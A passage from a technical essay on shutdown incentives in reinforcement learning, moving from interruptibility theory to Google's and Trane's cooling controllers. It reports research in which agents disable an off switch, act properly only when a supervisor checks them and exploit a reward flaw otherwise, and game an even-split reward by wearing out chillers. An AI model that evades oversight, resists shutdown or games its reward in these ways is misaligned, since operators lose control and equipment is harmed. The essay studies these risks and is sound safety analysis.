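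Dropping interrupted runs keeps the controller from learning anything about handbacks, but *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) warns that removing them is likely to introduce a bias of its own. In the cooling plant, suppose a bolder setting draws only 850 kW, but in half of all runs the server hall warms up, an operator hands back control after one step, and the fallback has to draw 1,100 kW to recover. The uninterrupted runs score −212.5 and the interrupted ones −254.2, for an average of −233.3, which is worse than the ordinary setting's −225. If the engineers drop the interrupted runs, the bolder setting scores −212.5 and appears better. Averaging power over only the observed steps creates the same bias, because the 1,100 kW draw always comes later. The controller still has no reason to avoid operators as such, but it also gets no training signal against the behaviour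 that made them step in.

Other researchers have tried to supply the missing steps or to avoid comparing runs of different lengths. Riedl and Harrison's *Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes that after someone presses the button, the agent should continue collecting reward in a simulation. For the cooling plant, an accurate simulation would bring the return back to −225. The coin-collecting experiments that Thorstad describes score an agent against the best possible result for a game of the same length. That standard would compare a one-step run at −75 only with other one-step runs.

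### Agents that learn as if nobody will interrupt them

Orseau and Armstrong set out to find learning algorithms whose policies are not distorted by interruptions. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so the robot earns 0. If the robot treats these interruptions as part of its task when it learns, carrying boxes yields 0.5 on average, and the robot has more reason to stay indoors. The owners, however, wanted the outdoor work done and considered the rain their own problem.

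"Safely Interruptible Agents" models an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own actions that leaves the environment unchanged. When someone presses the interrupt button, the agent follows a substitute policy, such as stopping or stepping back from a ledge. Under the paper's definition, a learning algorithm is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it comes to act as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again.

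Whether an algorithm qualifies can depend on a single term in its target. Sarsa is a close relative of Q-learning, and their targets differ only in the value they use for the next state:

Q-learning target = r + γ × (value of the best action in the next state)

Sarsa target = r + γ × (value of the action actually taken in the next state)

If an operator overrides the next action, Sarsa's target reflects the override, but Q-learning's does not. Suppose the learned controller at the cooling plant could choose the fallback's settings itself, and the records continue through the handback. Q-learning's value for the first step then approaches −225 regardless of how often operators intervene, because better settings were available for the rest of the run. Sarsa's value ends up between −225 and −241.7, depending on how often operators intervene.

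Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. In their counterexample, an agent earns 1 per step by moving to a state where an interruption can force it to take a worthless action, or 0.9 per step by staying away. At a discount factor of 0.5, moving there is worth 2 without interruptions, and staying away is worth 1.8. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, moving there is worth less than 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay away. A small change, which they call Safe Sarsa, makes the algorithm safely interruptible. After an interruption, its target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the imposed action.

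The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. The button must sometimes fail so that the agent keeps exploring, so the probability that a press takes effect starts below 1 and approaches 1 over time. Under one schedule in the paper, with its constant at the maximum, about 7% of presses would still fail after a million steps, which is nine and a half years at five minutes a step. A smaller constant would reduce that figure, but an operator who needs the equipment back will want every press to work. The theorem is therefore a poor guide for a controller that learns on a live plant.

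The result also fails if a terminal flag marks the handback as the end of the run. Q-learning's target for the first step is then −75, as in the table, because it no longer includes the maximum over later actions. The algorithm is safely interruptible only when the record shows the interruption as a change of action.

Orseau and Armstrong also constructed an idealised agent that no computer could run. It can learn any deterministic computable environment and is still safely interruptible in a weaker, long-run average sense. They offered it as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would have to resist shutdown. They left two gaps that matter for industry. It was unclear whether policy search methods, which adjust a policy directly, could easily be made safely interruptible. Scheduled interruptions, such as an hour off at two every morning, may also need a completely different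 approach, because people would want the agent to anticipate them and leave its work in good order. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) examined interruptions when several agents learn side by side.

### What happens when the executed action differs from the chosen one

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied a general setting in which the action that reaches the environment may differ from the one the policy chose, whether because of an operator, a safety filter or a damaged motor. They showed that whether an algorithm is safe to interrupt in this setting depends on the exact quantity it optimises. This corrected a common summary of the earlier work, which held that off-policy algorithms, which can learn about one policy while following another, are safe to interrupt and on-policy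 algorithms are not.

Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best if nobody modified any action. So does an on-policy version of Sarsa whose target uses an action drawn from its own policy. Ordinary Sarsa, which uses the executed action, takes account of future overrides but not of an override in the present step. It can therefore learn to steer towards situations with fewer overrides. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those with the highest total reward, take account of both present and future overrides, including ways to avoid triggering them.

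Langlois and Everitt tested the four methods on a task with a supervisor. The agent could work in a simulation, where doing the job properly earned 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1, or in reality, where the same choices earned 2 and 3. Before letting the agent act in reality, the supervisor checked what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real job and the agent received −3. Q-learning and the modified Sarsa chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw, so the supervisor kept aborting the job. Ordinary Sarsa chose the simulation and exploited the flaw there. Evolution strategies learned to behave properly in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality, which earned the most. Each method produced the same result in all 100 of its training runs.

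Langlois and Everitt argue that the methods that kept getting caught may be preferable despite their low scores, because they make the faulty reward obvious to the supervisor. I think their indifference to being caught is a more serious drawback in industrial equipment, where it extends to damage.

If the records hold the valve's actual movement instead of the movement the policy commanded, an algorithm that ignores overrides will also ignore a valve that has begun to stick.

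Their results on two older tasks show the same trade-off. In one, an agent can disable its off switch. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its actions are random. Q-learning and the modified Sarsa generally left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. An engineer can get the desired behaviour in both tasks only by deciding case by case whether to record a disturbance as a changed action or as part of the environment.

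### The off-switch grid

Both tasks come from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test environments from DeepMind. In the off-switch task, the agent has to cross a grid to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. Its path leads through a corridor with an interruption tile. In half of all runs, the tile freezes the agent until the run ends at step 100, and the agent keeps losing 1 point per step. A button elsewhere on the grid disables the interruption, but reaching it takes longer.

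In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the direct path takes 8 steps and the detour to the button takes 12. An uninterrupted run therefore scores 42 without the button and 38 with it, while a frozen agent scores −100. The average score without the button is −29, so an agent that maximises the ordinary return gains 67 points by taking four extra steps to reach the button.

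Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of neural-network agent for a million steps each. A2C, an on-policy method, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an elaboration of Q-learning, did not, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts. But Rainbow's result depended on which action it learned from. When the tile froze an agent that had chosen to move left, the program in effect replaced "left" with "up", which ran the agent into a wall. Leike and colleagues had to change Rainbow's code so that it learned from "up", the executed action. If it had learned from "left", the records would have shown that moving left often fails on that tile, and Rainbow would have treated the interruption as part of the environment.

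Researchers still use the grid, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses it to test agents built on language models. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications* gives such agents the layout and the rules of movement but does not mention any safety objective, so they have to learn from experience to leave the button alone. Unlike a valve controller, a language model can draw on text about off switches in its training data.

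### Temporary overrides in simulated drones

*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, October 2026) describes an experiment closer to a working control system. The researchers trained policies to steer a simulated drone through traffic while a supervisor occasionally took over the steering and then returned it. The policies had a memory that summarised their past observations. After an override, this memory held less usable information about the task, and collisions became more likely once the policy was steering again. The best of three new designs, which gave the policy a signal that someone had overridden it, cut collisions after overrides by 74% compared with a standard policy trained on the same interruptions.

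Conrad and colleagues exclude overridden steps from the direct update to the policy, because the policy did not choose those actions. They keep the steps' rewards in the returns that train the value estimate, so decisions made before an override can still gain or lose credit for what happened during it. This corresponds to counting the fallback's energy in the cooling example. Keeping these rewards gave the drone little reason to avoid overrides, because the program set their timing at random during training and no steering command could change it.

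The memory problem does not affect every controller. Conrad and colleagues consider interruptions irrelevant for low-level stabilisation and for short-range collision avoidance without memory, where a controller can choose its next command from current measurements. A plant controller that keeps a summary of the past hour could still have the problem when it resumes control.

### How far a grid resembles a plant

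In the off-switch grid, the agent can take a short detour to a button that always disables the interruption. An industrial controller that sets temperatures or valve openings has no such button. It can affect the chance of a handback only through the condition of the equipment and how operators judge its actions, and these effects are weaker and noisier than the button's.

Interruptions in the grid are also frequent and greatly reduce the agent's score. A million steps, in runs of at most 100, make at least 10,000 runs, and an agent that uses the corridor freezes in about half of them. At five minutes a step, a plant would need nine and a half years to produce as many rows, probably with far fewer handbacks. A frozen agent scores 142 points less than in a successful run, whereas a handback at the invented cooling plant adds only 16.7 kWh to 225, because a competent fallback takes over. With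 so few handbacks, noise could easily hide so small a difference.

The gridworld's interruption tile freezes the agent at random, whatever it was about to do, but a plant operator intervenes because something looks wrong. Handbacks therefore cluster around particular actions and conditions. This makes them easier to learn from than their number suggests, but it also worsens the bias from dropping them from the training records. Leike and colleagues caution that their grids leave out every problem that comes from complexity, and that a test suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove that none exists.

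## Google's data-centre cooling controllers

Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. In the cooling plant that Google's patents describe, air carries the heat from the servers to a water circuit, which passes it to a second circuit, and cooling towers or large fans release it outdoors. The pumps, towers and chillers (large refrigeration machines) all draw power, and the most energy-efficient way to divide the work among them changes with the weather and the server load. Google's operators used rules and experience to divide the work before machine learning took over part of the job.

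### From recommendations to direct control

Google's first model only predicted efficiency. Gao (2014), in *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization*, trained a neural network on operating data to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), a building's total energy use divided by that of its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.1, cooling and other overheads add 10% to the computing equipment's energy use. The network's PUE predictions were wrong by 0.004 on average.

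Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, described a system that recommended settings for operators to carry out. On a typical day of testing at a live data centre, PUE dropped sharply when engineers turned the recommendations on and jumped back up when they turned them off. Evans and Gao reported the cut in cooling energy as "up to 40 percent" in one passage and as a consistent 40% in another. They also reported a 15% cut in PUE overhead, which would lower a PUE of 1.12 to about 1.10.

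Operators reported that they had learned useful habits from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The direct-control system that Gamble and Gao announced in August 2018 made the changes itself, so operators no longer had to. Gamble and Gao reported that efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline when autonomous control began and around 30% better nine months later, measured in kilowatts of electricity per ton of cooling (a ton is about 3.5 kilowatts of heat removed).

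The 2016 test compared periods with and without the recommendations, while the 2018 figure of 30% compares performance under AI control with performance before it, so the 30% figure doesn't show that direct control did worse than the recommendations. Gamble and Gao say savings rose from 12% to 30% because the training data grew, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate that effect from changes to the equipment or its operating limits. They had also kept the controller within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety.

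### One five-minute cycle

In each cycle, a program in the cloud collects the sensor readings, and neural networks predict how combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The program discards combinations that fail its safety constraints or have low confidence estimates, then sends the site the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use. The local control system checks the settings against its own constraints and applies them if they pass.

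Gamble and Gao do not explain the calculation behind these steps. *Optimizing Data Center Controls Using Neural Networks* (Evans, Gao and colleagues, 2020), a patent that DeepMind filed in January 2017, probably describes a forerunner, although patents also cover variants that may never have been built. The program turns each continuous setting into a list of values, such as a valve opening in steps of 5%, and lists every possible combination of values across the settings. Seven settings with 21 values each would give 1.8 billion combinations, which fits Gamble and Gao's remark that there are billions of potential actions.

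One combination of settings in the patent has a cooling-tower setpoint of 68 degrees, a bypass valve at 27 degrees, a condenser pump at 500 revolutions per minute and ten cooling units running. Constraint networks predict the temperature and pressure each combination would produce, and the program discards any combination likely to break a limit. An ensemble of perhaps ten networks, each trained on a different random sample of the records, then predicts the PUE for the rest.

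The program can rank the remaining combinations by the ensemble's average prediction plus a penalty for disagreement among the networks. Suppose combination A has an average predicted PUE of 1.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and combination B has 1.11 with 0.002. If the penalty is one standard deviation, A scores 1.12 and B scores 1.112, so the program picks B, which has the lower score. When exploring, it subtracts the standard deviation instead and picks A, because trying A would yield more information. Gamble and Gao mention only the cautious use of uncertainty.

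They don't list the 2018 system's actions either. In winter, the system surprised operators by producing colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. Dan Fuenffinger, the operator who described this in the announcement, is also a named inventor on one of Google's patent applications.

### The objective and the horizon

Evans and Gao trained the 2016 networks on average future PUE. Gamble and Gao describe minimising energy consumption and report results in kilowatts per ton. The 2017 patent also allows the target to be water use, electricity cost or the computing load a site can carry. The exact training target in 2018 is therefore uncertain, but all the energy measures still apply after the controller hands back control, since something still has to cool the building. Averages and ratios also avoid the distortion that made switching off look like a saving in the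 earlier cooling example.

In the patent, the networks learn to predict the PUE a set time after the program chooses the settings. That time can be more than thirty minutes, and one version specifies an hour. The constraint networks also predict an hour ahead, as they did in 2016. *Integrating Machine Learning into Control Systems for Industrial Facilities* (Gao, Gamble and colleagues, 2022), a Google patent application that dates back to April 2017, counts anything from ten minutes upwards as long-term. At one decision every five minutes, an hour covers twelve decisions. Gamble and Gao do not state how far ahead the 2018 system predicts.

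Both patent documents also describe a variant with a one-day horizon, which predicts results on the assumption that the program will keep choosing the best settings each hour. Such a controller could choose settings that make one hour worse if they make the whole day better. Its horizon would be long enough to cover most interventions by operators, but, like Q-learning, it would value each action as though nobody were going to override the later ones.

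### The eight safety mechanisms

Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms. The last column of the table is an inference about the traces each mechanism could leave, because Gamble and Gao do not describe how any of the mechanisms were handled in the training data or how often the controller lost control of the cooling.

| Mechanism | What it does | Possible trace in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | Checks whether AI control is breaking a safety constraint | None directly, though an alarm may prompt an exit |
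| Automatic failover | Moves the cooling to a neutral state after a breach | Later readings reflect the neutral state and whatever runs next |
| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover | Some readings reflect a mixture of old and new settings |
| Two-layer verification | Checks each action in the cloud and again at the site | After a refusal, the log may hold the proposed settings or the ones the equipment used |
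| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud program and the site in contact | A lost connection may leave a gap or a period under the rules |
| Uncertainty estimation | Discards actions in which the program has low confidence | Rarely tried settings stay rare |
| Rules and heuristics as backup | Run the cooling after an exit from AI control | Readings show the efficiency of the rules |
| Human override | Lets an operator's command supersede any AI action | The log may credit the AI with the effects of a person's settings |

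The most direct form of switch-off here is the operators' ability to exit machine-learning control. Gao and colleagues describe how this could work. To determine whether to adopt the learning system's settings, a local controller first checks whether machine-learning mode is on. An operator can turn that mode off by hand, so this exit does not depend on the learned system's output. The learning system can also turn the mode off through a mode setting, but the application does not explain when it would. The mode is not among the examples of settings that the networks score for efficiency.

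Gamble and Gao do not define the neutral state used in an automatic failover. In the patent application, the local controller rejects proposed settings if any falls outside its permitted range, such as running eleven cooling towers when the limit is ten. It can also reject them if recent proposals have changed too quickly or varied too much, or if a sensor reading at the site is out of range. It may then hold the last settings known to be good while switching to the rule-based system. That would provide a neutral state and a smooth transfer, though Google may have built the 2018 failover differently.

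The local controller also hands control back to the rules when equipment fails, or when a regular signal from the learning system, called a heartbeat, stops for longer than a set time. If these events are unrelated to the settings, they add noise to the training data without teaching the networks to favour one setting over another.

### Whether exits could reach the training data

Suppose the controller chooses settings at 10:00, an operator exits AI control at 10:20, and the training target for the 10:00 decision is the PUE at 11:00. If engineers keep that training example, it pairs the learned controller's settings with the efficiency measured under the rules that replaced it. The same problem affects about a dozen decisions made in the hour before the exit.

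If the rules are less efficient, those settings look worse than they were. Gamble and Gao's 30% improvement gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. If the backup rules perform at the historical baseline, cooling that takes 0.70 units of energy under the learned controller takes 1.00 under the rules. Settings that raise the chance of an immediate exit by one percentage point then add 0.003 units to expected energy use, or about 0.4%. A controller trained on such rows would accept up to that much extra energy use to avoid the added chance of an exit. This would be a shutdown incentive, even though nothing in the networks represents being switched off.

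The networks could learn to associate particular settings with operators' exits only if exits followed those settings often enough to stand out from the effects of weather and server load. Operators might have created such a pattern by exiting when the water was unusually cold, but Gamble and Gao report the operators' surprise without mentioning any exit. The confidence filter could also lead the program to avoid settings that prompt exits, without any incentive to prevent exits. Operators have most reason to distrust settings they have rarely seen, and the networks are likely to disagree most about those settings, so the program would discard many of them.

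Evans and colleagues describe an option to retrain on the PUE that follows each recommendation. Gamble and Gao write that such systems improve with more data, so the 2018 system probably retrained on records of its own operation. Their count of training examples rose by about 68 million in ten months, but one decision every five minutes comes to only about 88,000 per site in that time. Google would have needed nearly 800 sites to make 68 million decisions, so the count must include something other than decisions, and it does not show what the records contained.

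Engineers could have kept exits out of the efficiency data by dropping the hour before each one, or by giving the networks an input that identified the active controller. Dropping the hour before an automatic failover, however, would also remove the breaches that the constraint networks have to learn to predict. Engineers could drop those rows from the efficiency networks' data and keep them for the constraint networks, but neither the announcement nor the patents mention such a split.

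### Whether the system counts as reinforcement learning

The 2018 announcement never uses the term "reinforcement learning". Others have used it, including ITPro in *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI* and Sequoia Capital in the introduction to its interview *Phaidra's Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*.

The technical documents are less clear. Evans and colleagues describe supervised learning, in which networks learn to predict recorded outcomes, but also say the models contain a "reinforcement learning loop" with a reward signal and exploration. In the later application, Gao and colleagues write that the neural network "may be trained using reinforcement learning" on measured or calculated efficiency.

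*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence. It describes its core algorithm as "similar" to the one in Google's data centres. The team came from DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane, and Jerry Luo is also an inventor on Google's patent application. The paper notes that the team's controller managed several chillers, which gave it many more possible actions and constraints than Google's. Cooling demand also changed more often than in a Google data centre.

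In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) counts the controller that Luo and colleagues tested as reinforcement learning, but does not count Google's data-centre cooling without a public primary source showing that it used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control. A few paragraphs earlier, however, Rawat describes the commercial work as building on "earlier reinforcement learning" for Google's data centres.

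The paper by Luo and colleagues is close to the source Rawat asks for, since people from the companies behind the 2018 system wrote it. It is good evidence that the system can fairly be called reinforcement learning. But the word "similar" does not specify the 2018 system's target, horizon or retraining schedule, which determine whether an exit could affect later decisions.

Predictive control and reinforcement learning also overlap. A program that predicts the results of various settings and chooses the best one is doing predictive control. If its predictions cover the effects of later decisions, and engineers keep retraining it on data from its own operation, the process is also a form of policy iteration, a standard reinforcement-learning method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Calling the system predictive control would not rule out a shutdown incentive, because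 even a network trained only once could learn to give lower scores to settings that tended to precede exits.

### A separate controller on the server floor

In 2018, another Google team published a controller for a different part of the cooling system. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Lu and colleagues describe DeepMind's earlier work as changing the temperature of the water leaving the cooling tower and the setpoints for injecting chilled water. Their controller acted inside the server hall, where it set the fan speed and water-valve opening of many dozens of air-handling units, which blow cooled air towards the servers.

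The controller began with a model that predicted no change. For three hours, each fan and valve followed a random walk within a safe range taken from past operation, with a limit on how far it could move in each 30-second step. The controller used the results to fit a linear model, which predicts each temperature and pressure as a weighted sum of nearby readings and control settings from the previous five steps.

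Like other model predictive controllers, it then planned afresh at every step, choosing the sequence of moves with the lowest total cost. The cost of each step was:

cost = sum of q × (reading − setpoint)² + sum of r × (control − its minimum)²

The first sum covers temperatures and pressures, and the second covers fan speeds and valve openings. The weights q and r set the trade-off between staying on target and using less power and water. Lazic and colleagues do not give the length of the sequence, but they report about 1,200 variables, two for each unit at each step. With 60 units, that would be ten steps, or five minutes.

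The researchers tested the value of the random exploration by training two other models. One used a week of records from the existing PID controllers, 56 times as much data as the exploration had produced. The other used three hours of data from a controller that always took the action that seemed best at the time. Each model then ran the cooling for about a day. When temperatures and pressures were close to target, the average cost was 110.2 with the model trained on exploration data, 117.9 with the model trained on PID records and 140.4 with the third model. The PID controllers had kept conditions so steady that their records contained little information about the effects of other settings.

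The new controller had an average cost of 116.7, compared with 142.2 for the PID controllers. The PID controllers' cost was lower when the incoming water was cool and the servers lightly loaded (95.3 against 106.4), but much higher when the water was warm and the load heavy (187.8 against 128.7). The new controller's running cost in money was 94% of the PID controllers' with similar setpoints, and 90.7% when it directly controlled the temperature beside the servers. The comparison used one day of the new controller and a week of the old ones, and Lazic and colleagues say that a precise estimate would need longer experiments.

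This controller has much less opportunity to develop a shutdown incentive. Its model learns how temperatures and pressures respond to fans and valves, while a fixed formula scores the results. If an operator took over the fans, the data would still correctly describe how the room responds, as long as the log recorded the fans' actual speeds. The controller also assumes that it will carry out every move in each plan, so it never accounts for being switched off when it compares plans.

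*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic et al., 2018) does not describe a fallback controller, an automatic handback or a way for operators to exit AI control. The engineers could evidently switch controllers, because they ran the old and new ones in separate periods. For safety during exploration, the paper describes limits on each control's range and how fast it could change. In the published NIPS reviews, one reviewer asked whether the team had also monitored temperatures at critical points. Since the controller set fans and valves directly, a way to return to PID control would have mattered more here than in a system that sends only setpoints.

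### Google's cooling announcements in 2025 and 2026

Google does not appear to have published an update on the 2018 controller in 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether the system still runs and, if so, at how many sites and with what objective. Its June 2026 announcements dealt with other parts of cooling. Axios' *Google pushes water standards amid data center backlash* (2026) covers Google guidelines that include avoiding water-intensive cooling where water is scarce. *Introducing Brazos* (Padilla and Iyengar, 2026) describes a rack-mounted liquid-cooling system that releases heat from powerful chips into the air, so that operators can install them in air-cooled data centres. According to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026), Google's data centres are becoming more efficient, but its AI infrastructure is growing faster, and its electricity and water use reached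 record levels in 2025.

Trade publications still repeat the older results, sometimes with added claims. In January, Data Centre Magazine (2026) wrote that DeepMind's networks had been running across Google's global fleet since 2016. That goes further than the earlier reports. In 2016, Evans and Gao reported tests at a live data centre and a plan to expand, and in 2018, Gamble and Gao claimed direct control at "multiple" data centres. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) calls the 2016 saving the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that such figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator could save.

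## The cooling controller tested with Trane in two commercial facilities

DeepMind and Google tested BCOOLER, a controller related to Google's data-centre system, with the equipment company Trane at two commercial sites. Luo and colleagues give its training target, horizon and retraining schedule, all of which are uncertain from the public record on the data-centre system. They also list the conditions under which BCOOLER lost control of the plant.

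BCOOLER is related to, but not the same as, the system that Gamble and Gao announced, so a fact about one may not hold for the other. BCOOLER follows much the same steps as those described in the patent by Evans and colleagues, but its networks predict only 15 minutes ahead instead of up to an hour.

### What the controller read and set

One site was a university plant that supplied chilled water to several campus buildings. The other was a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

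Trane's fallback controller was a set of hand-written rules, called a sequence of operations, that ran inside the building management system. Every five minutes, BCOOLER read 50 measurements, which engineers had picked from the 176 available, and sent 12 settings to the building management system. That system checked the settings for safety and could change them before passing them to the equipment. At one of the sites, BCOOLER had the following action space.

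| Setting | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Water temperature for chillers 1, 2 and 3 (three separate settings) | 40 to 52 °F |
| Number of chillers running their compressors | 0 to 3 |
| Number of cooling towers running | 1 to 3 |
| Cooling-tower water temperature | 40 to 100 °F |
| Flow of water to the towers | 700 to 5,400 gallons per minute |
| Number of pumps for that water | 1 to 3 |
| Pressure difference in the chilled-water circuit | 12.5 to 20 psi |
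| Number of chilled-water pumps | 1 to 3 |
| Number of chillers in free cooling | 0 to 3 |
| Chilled-water temperature in free cooling | 42 to 52 °F |

In free cooling, the plant uses cold outdoor air to chill the water and leaves the compressors off.

The number of chillers appears in the table, but Luo and colleagues wrote a set of rules to choose it and left the other settings to the networks. They did this because a controller can safely shut down a chiller only if it can predict whether the remaining ones will cope for the next two hours, whereas the other settings need only 5 to 15 minutes of foresight. Frequent starts wear chillers out, so chillers at the plant could turn on or off at most once every two hours.

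*Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wong, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation, by several of the same researchers, in which a single learned controller handled both jobs for two chillers. Its reward combined energy use, temperature and an even split of running time between the chillers. The controller learned to turn the chillers on and off every five minutes, which raised its score for an even split but would have damaged real machines. It ended training with a slightly higher return than a two-part design that switched chillers only every few hours. The researchers had tried penalizing frequent switching, but the controllers then struggled to learn anything useful.

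### How the program chose its settings

BCOOLER's reward for each five-minute step was minus the energy that the chiller plant used. The networks learned to predict a closely related quantity, the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes:

training label = energy used in the next 15 minutes ÷ 15 minutes

The return over those three steps is highest when average power is lowest. Luo and colleagues used a fixed cut-off without discounting, partly because facility managers found it easier to understand than a discount factor.

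The engineers also took each label from measured power, without bootstrapping from an estimate of later value, so no row in the training data needs a terminal flag. But they need a rule for labelling a row when BCOOLER loses control before the 15 minutes are up.

BCOOLER used ten neural networks with the same structure. They started from different random numbers and received the training data in different orders, so they tended to disagree about settings that the data covered poorly. Each network took the 50 measurements and 12 proposed settings as input and made 25 predictions. One was average power, and the other 24 were the highest or lowest values that certain readings, such as the water supply temperature, would reach within the 15 minutes.

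At each step, the program listed up to about 100,000 candidate combinations, all of which satisfied 59 rules about permitted settings. Most were close to the current settings, but a few were larger changes. The program then discarded any candidate that the networks predicted would push a reading past its limit, after adding a margin for their disagreement. For example, if the limit on supply water is 45 °F and the networks' predictions for a candidate average 44.6 °F with a standard deviation of 0.5 °F, the program treats the prediction as 45.1 °F and rejects the candidate.

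For 95% of decisions, the program ranked the remaining candidates by predicted power plus one standard deviation and took the lowest. For the other 5%, or about 14 exploratory decisions a day, it subtracted the standard deviation instead and picked at random, giving better odds to candidates with lower scores.

The engineers retrained the networks every day on data up to and including the latest day, so events recorded one day could affect the controller's actions the next. Luo and colleagues describe this as a form of policy iteration on the real plant.

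### Training on the controller's own data

When the project began, the team had less than a year of records from the period when Trane's rules ran the plant. These records were poor training data because the rules had used many of the same settings throughout. A network trained on them could predict power use accurately from the weather and the cooling load alone, which would make it useless for choosing between settings.

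Luo and colleagues tested for this problem by changing one setting at a time in the networks' inputs. Engineers knew, for example, that running two chillers at a low load wastes energy, but early versions of the networks predicted no difference. Choosing the inputs carefully helped, but the networks still failed to learn how the number of tower-water pumps affected energy use. The team then trained the networks only on data from periods when BCOOLER was in control, even though the rules had produced about ten times as much.

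*Energy-Efficient Cooling*, a September 2023 article in the newsletter *The Batch*, gives a different account, in which the networks trained first on the rules' data and later on a mixture of that and BCOOLER's own data. The researchers' own description is more authoritative. The two accounts may also refer to different stages, since BCOOLER had no data of its own on its first day.

The choice of data matters for shutdown because it removed nearly all evidence of how the plant behaves under the fallback controller. The training set excluded whole days run under Trane's rules, so the networks could learn about those rules' energy use only from the few minutes after control returned to them, and only if the engineers left those minutes in the labels.

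### Three months at each site

Each test lasted three months. BCOOLER and Trane's rules ran the plant on alternate days, so both faced similar weather and a similar mix of weekdays and weekends. Luo and colleagues excluded the two hours after each change of controller because the plant takes time to settle. They compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

BCOOLER used about 9% less energy than the rules at the university and about 13% less at the mixed-use building. It broke the limits on readings about as often as the rules did. The comparison was fairly demanding, because engineers had tuned the rules while preparing the sites. Luo and colleagues show results over time for one test. The savings grew during that test, but they cannot say whether this was due to more data, software fixes or cooler autumn weather. Savings were larger in cool weather and at low loads,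 probably because equipment near full capacity leaves little to optimise.

Some of the savings came from running the cooling towers harder to produce colder water, which cut the chillers' power use by more than it raised the towers'. BCOOLER also learned to correct for faulty sensors. At times, the sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the one on the main supply pipe. BCOOLER set that chiller to 47 °F, which brought the supply to exactly its 45 °F limit.

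In August 2026, Trane Technologies (2026) announced a different approach, a model predictive controller that can cool a building before electricity prices peak, with savings of up to 19% in early testing. The company describes the work as exploratory and plans field trials. It already sells a product called AI Control, which it credits to its BrainBox AI Lab, so AI Control does not appear to be BCOOLER under another name.

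### Who could end its control

At both sites, Trane's rules were in charge by default. BCOOLER could send settings, but the building management system ignored them until an operator flipped a switch to enable AI control. Control could then return to the rules in three unscheduled ways:

- DeepMind and Google's team or Trane could disable BCOOLER by hand if they were uncomfortable with its settings.
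- The system disengaged BCOOLER automatically if a reading broke its limit by more than a tolerated amount.
- BCOOLER also lost control if it produced no settings, because of a software fault or because no candidate satisfied all the constraints.

After a manual handback, Trane had to flip the switch again before BCOOLER could resume.

Luo and colleagues do not report how often any of this happened, but they describe some instances. The team found certain sensor problems only after noticing that BCOOLER had been "kicked out". At some steps the filter left no candidates. The engineers traced this to contradictory limits and worked with Trane to relax some of them. These handbacks resulted more from bad data and badly specified limits than from poor choices by BCOOLER.

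### Whether its settings could affect the switch

None of the twelve settings operates the switch. Setting the number of chillers to zero turns off the compressors, but BCOOLER still controls the pumps and towers. BCOOLER had no equivalent of the mode setting in the patent application by Gao and colleagues, and it could end its own control only by producing no settings. That happened before it compared any energy scores, so it never evaluated handing back control as one option among others.

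The settings could still indirectly affect the chance of a handback. Water that is too warm can exceed a limit and trigger automatic disengagement, and an unusual combination of pumps and towers can worry an engineer watching the system, who might then take back control.

The most frequent handbacks in the tests came at the end of each of BCOOLER's days, because Trane's rules were scheduled to run the next day. No choice of settings could have postponed these handbacks, so p_a and p_b in the earlier inequality are equal, and the left-hand side is zero however much the return differs after the handback.

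An incentive to avoid unscheduled handbacks is harder to rule out, because the constraint filter discarded settings that might break a limit and so avoided many of the conditions that would have led to BCOOLER's disengagement. But the filter doesn't estimate the chance of a handback, and the energy score has no term that rewards staying in control. If Trane had removed the automatic disengagement and kept the limits, the same trained networks would have discarded the same settings, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the controller was protecting its own operation.

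Other parts of the design made handbacks more likely. Energy savings often lie close to the limits, as the example of the 45 °F supply water shows, but a controller that gained from staying in control would have a reason to keep well away from them. BCOOLER added no extra margin except the one for disagreement among its networks. When every candidate failed the filter, it gave up control instead of trying the least bad option. It also did not check whether its current settings would leave it with any acceptable candidates five minutes later.

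### How far ahead a handback could count

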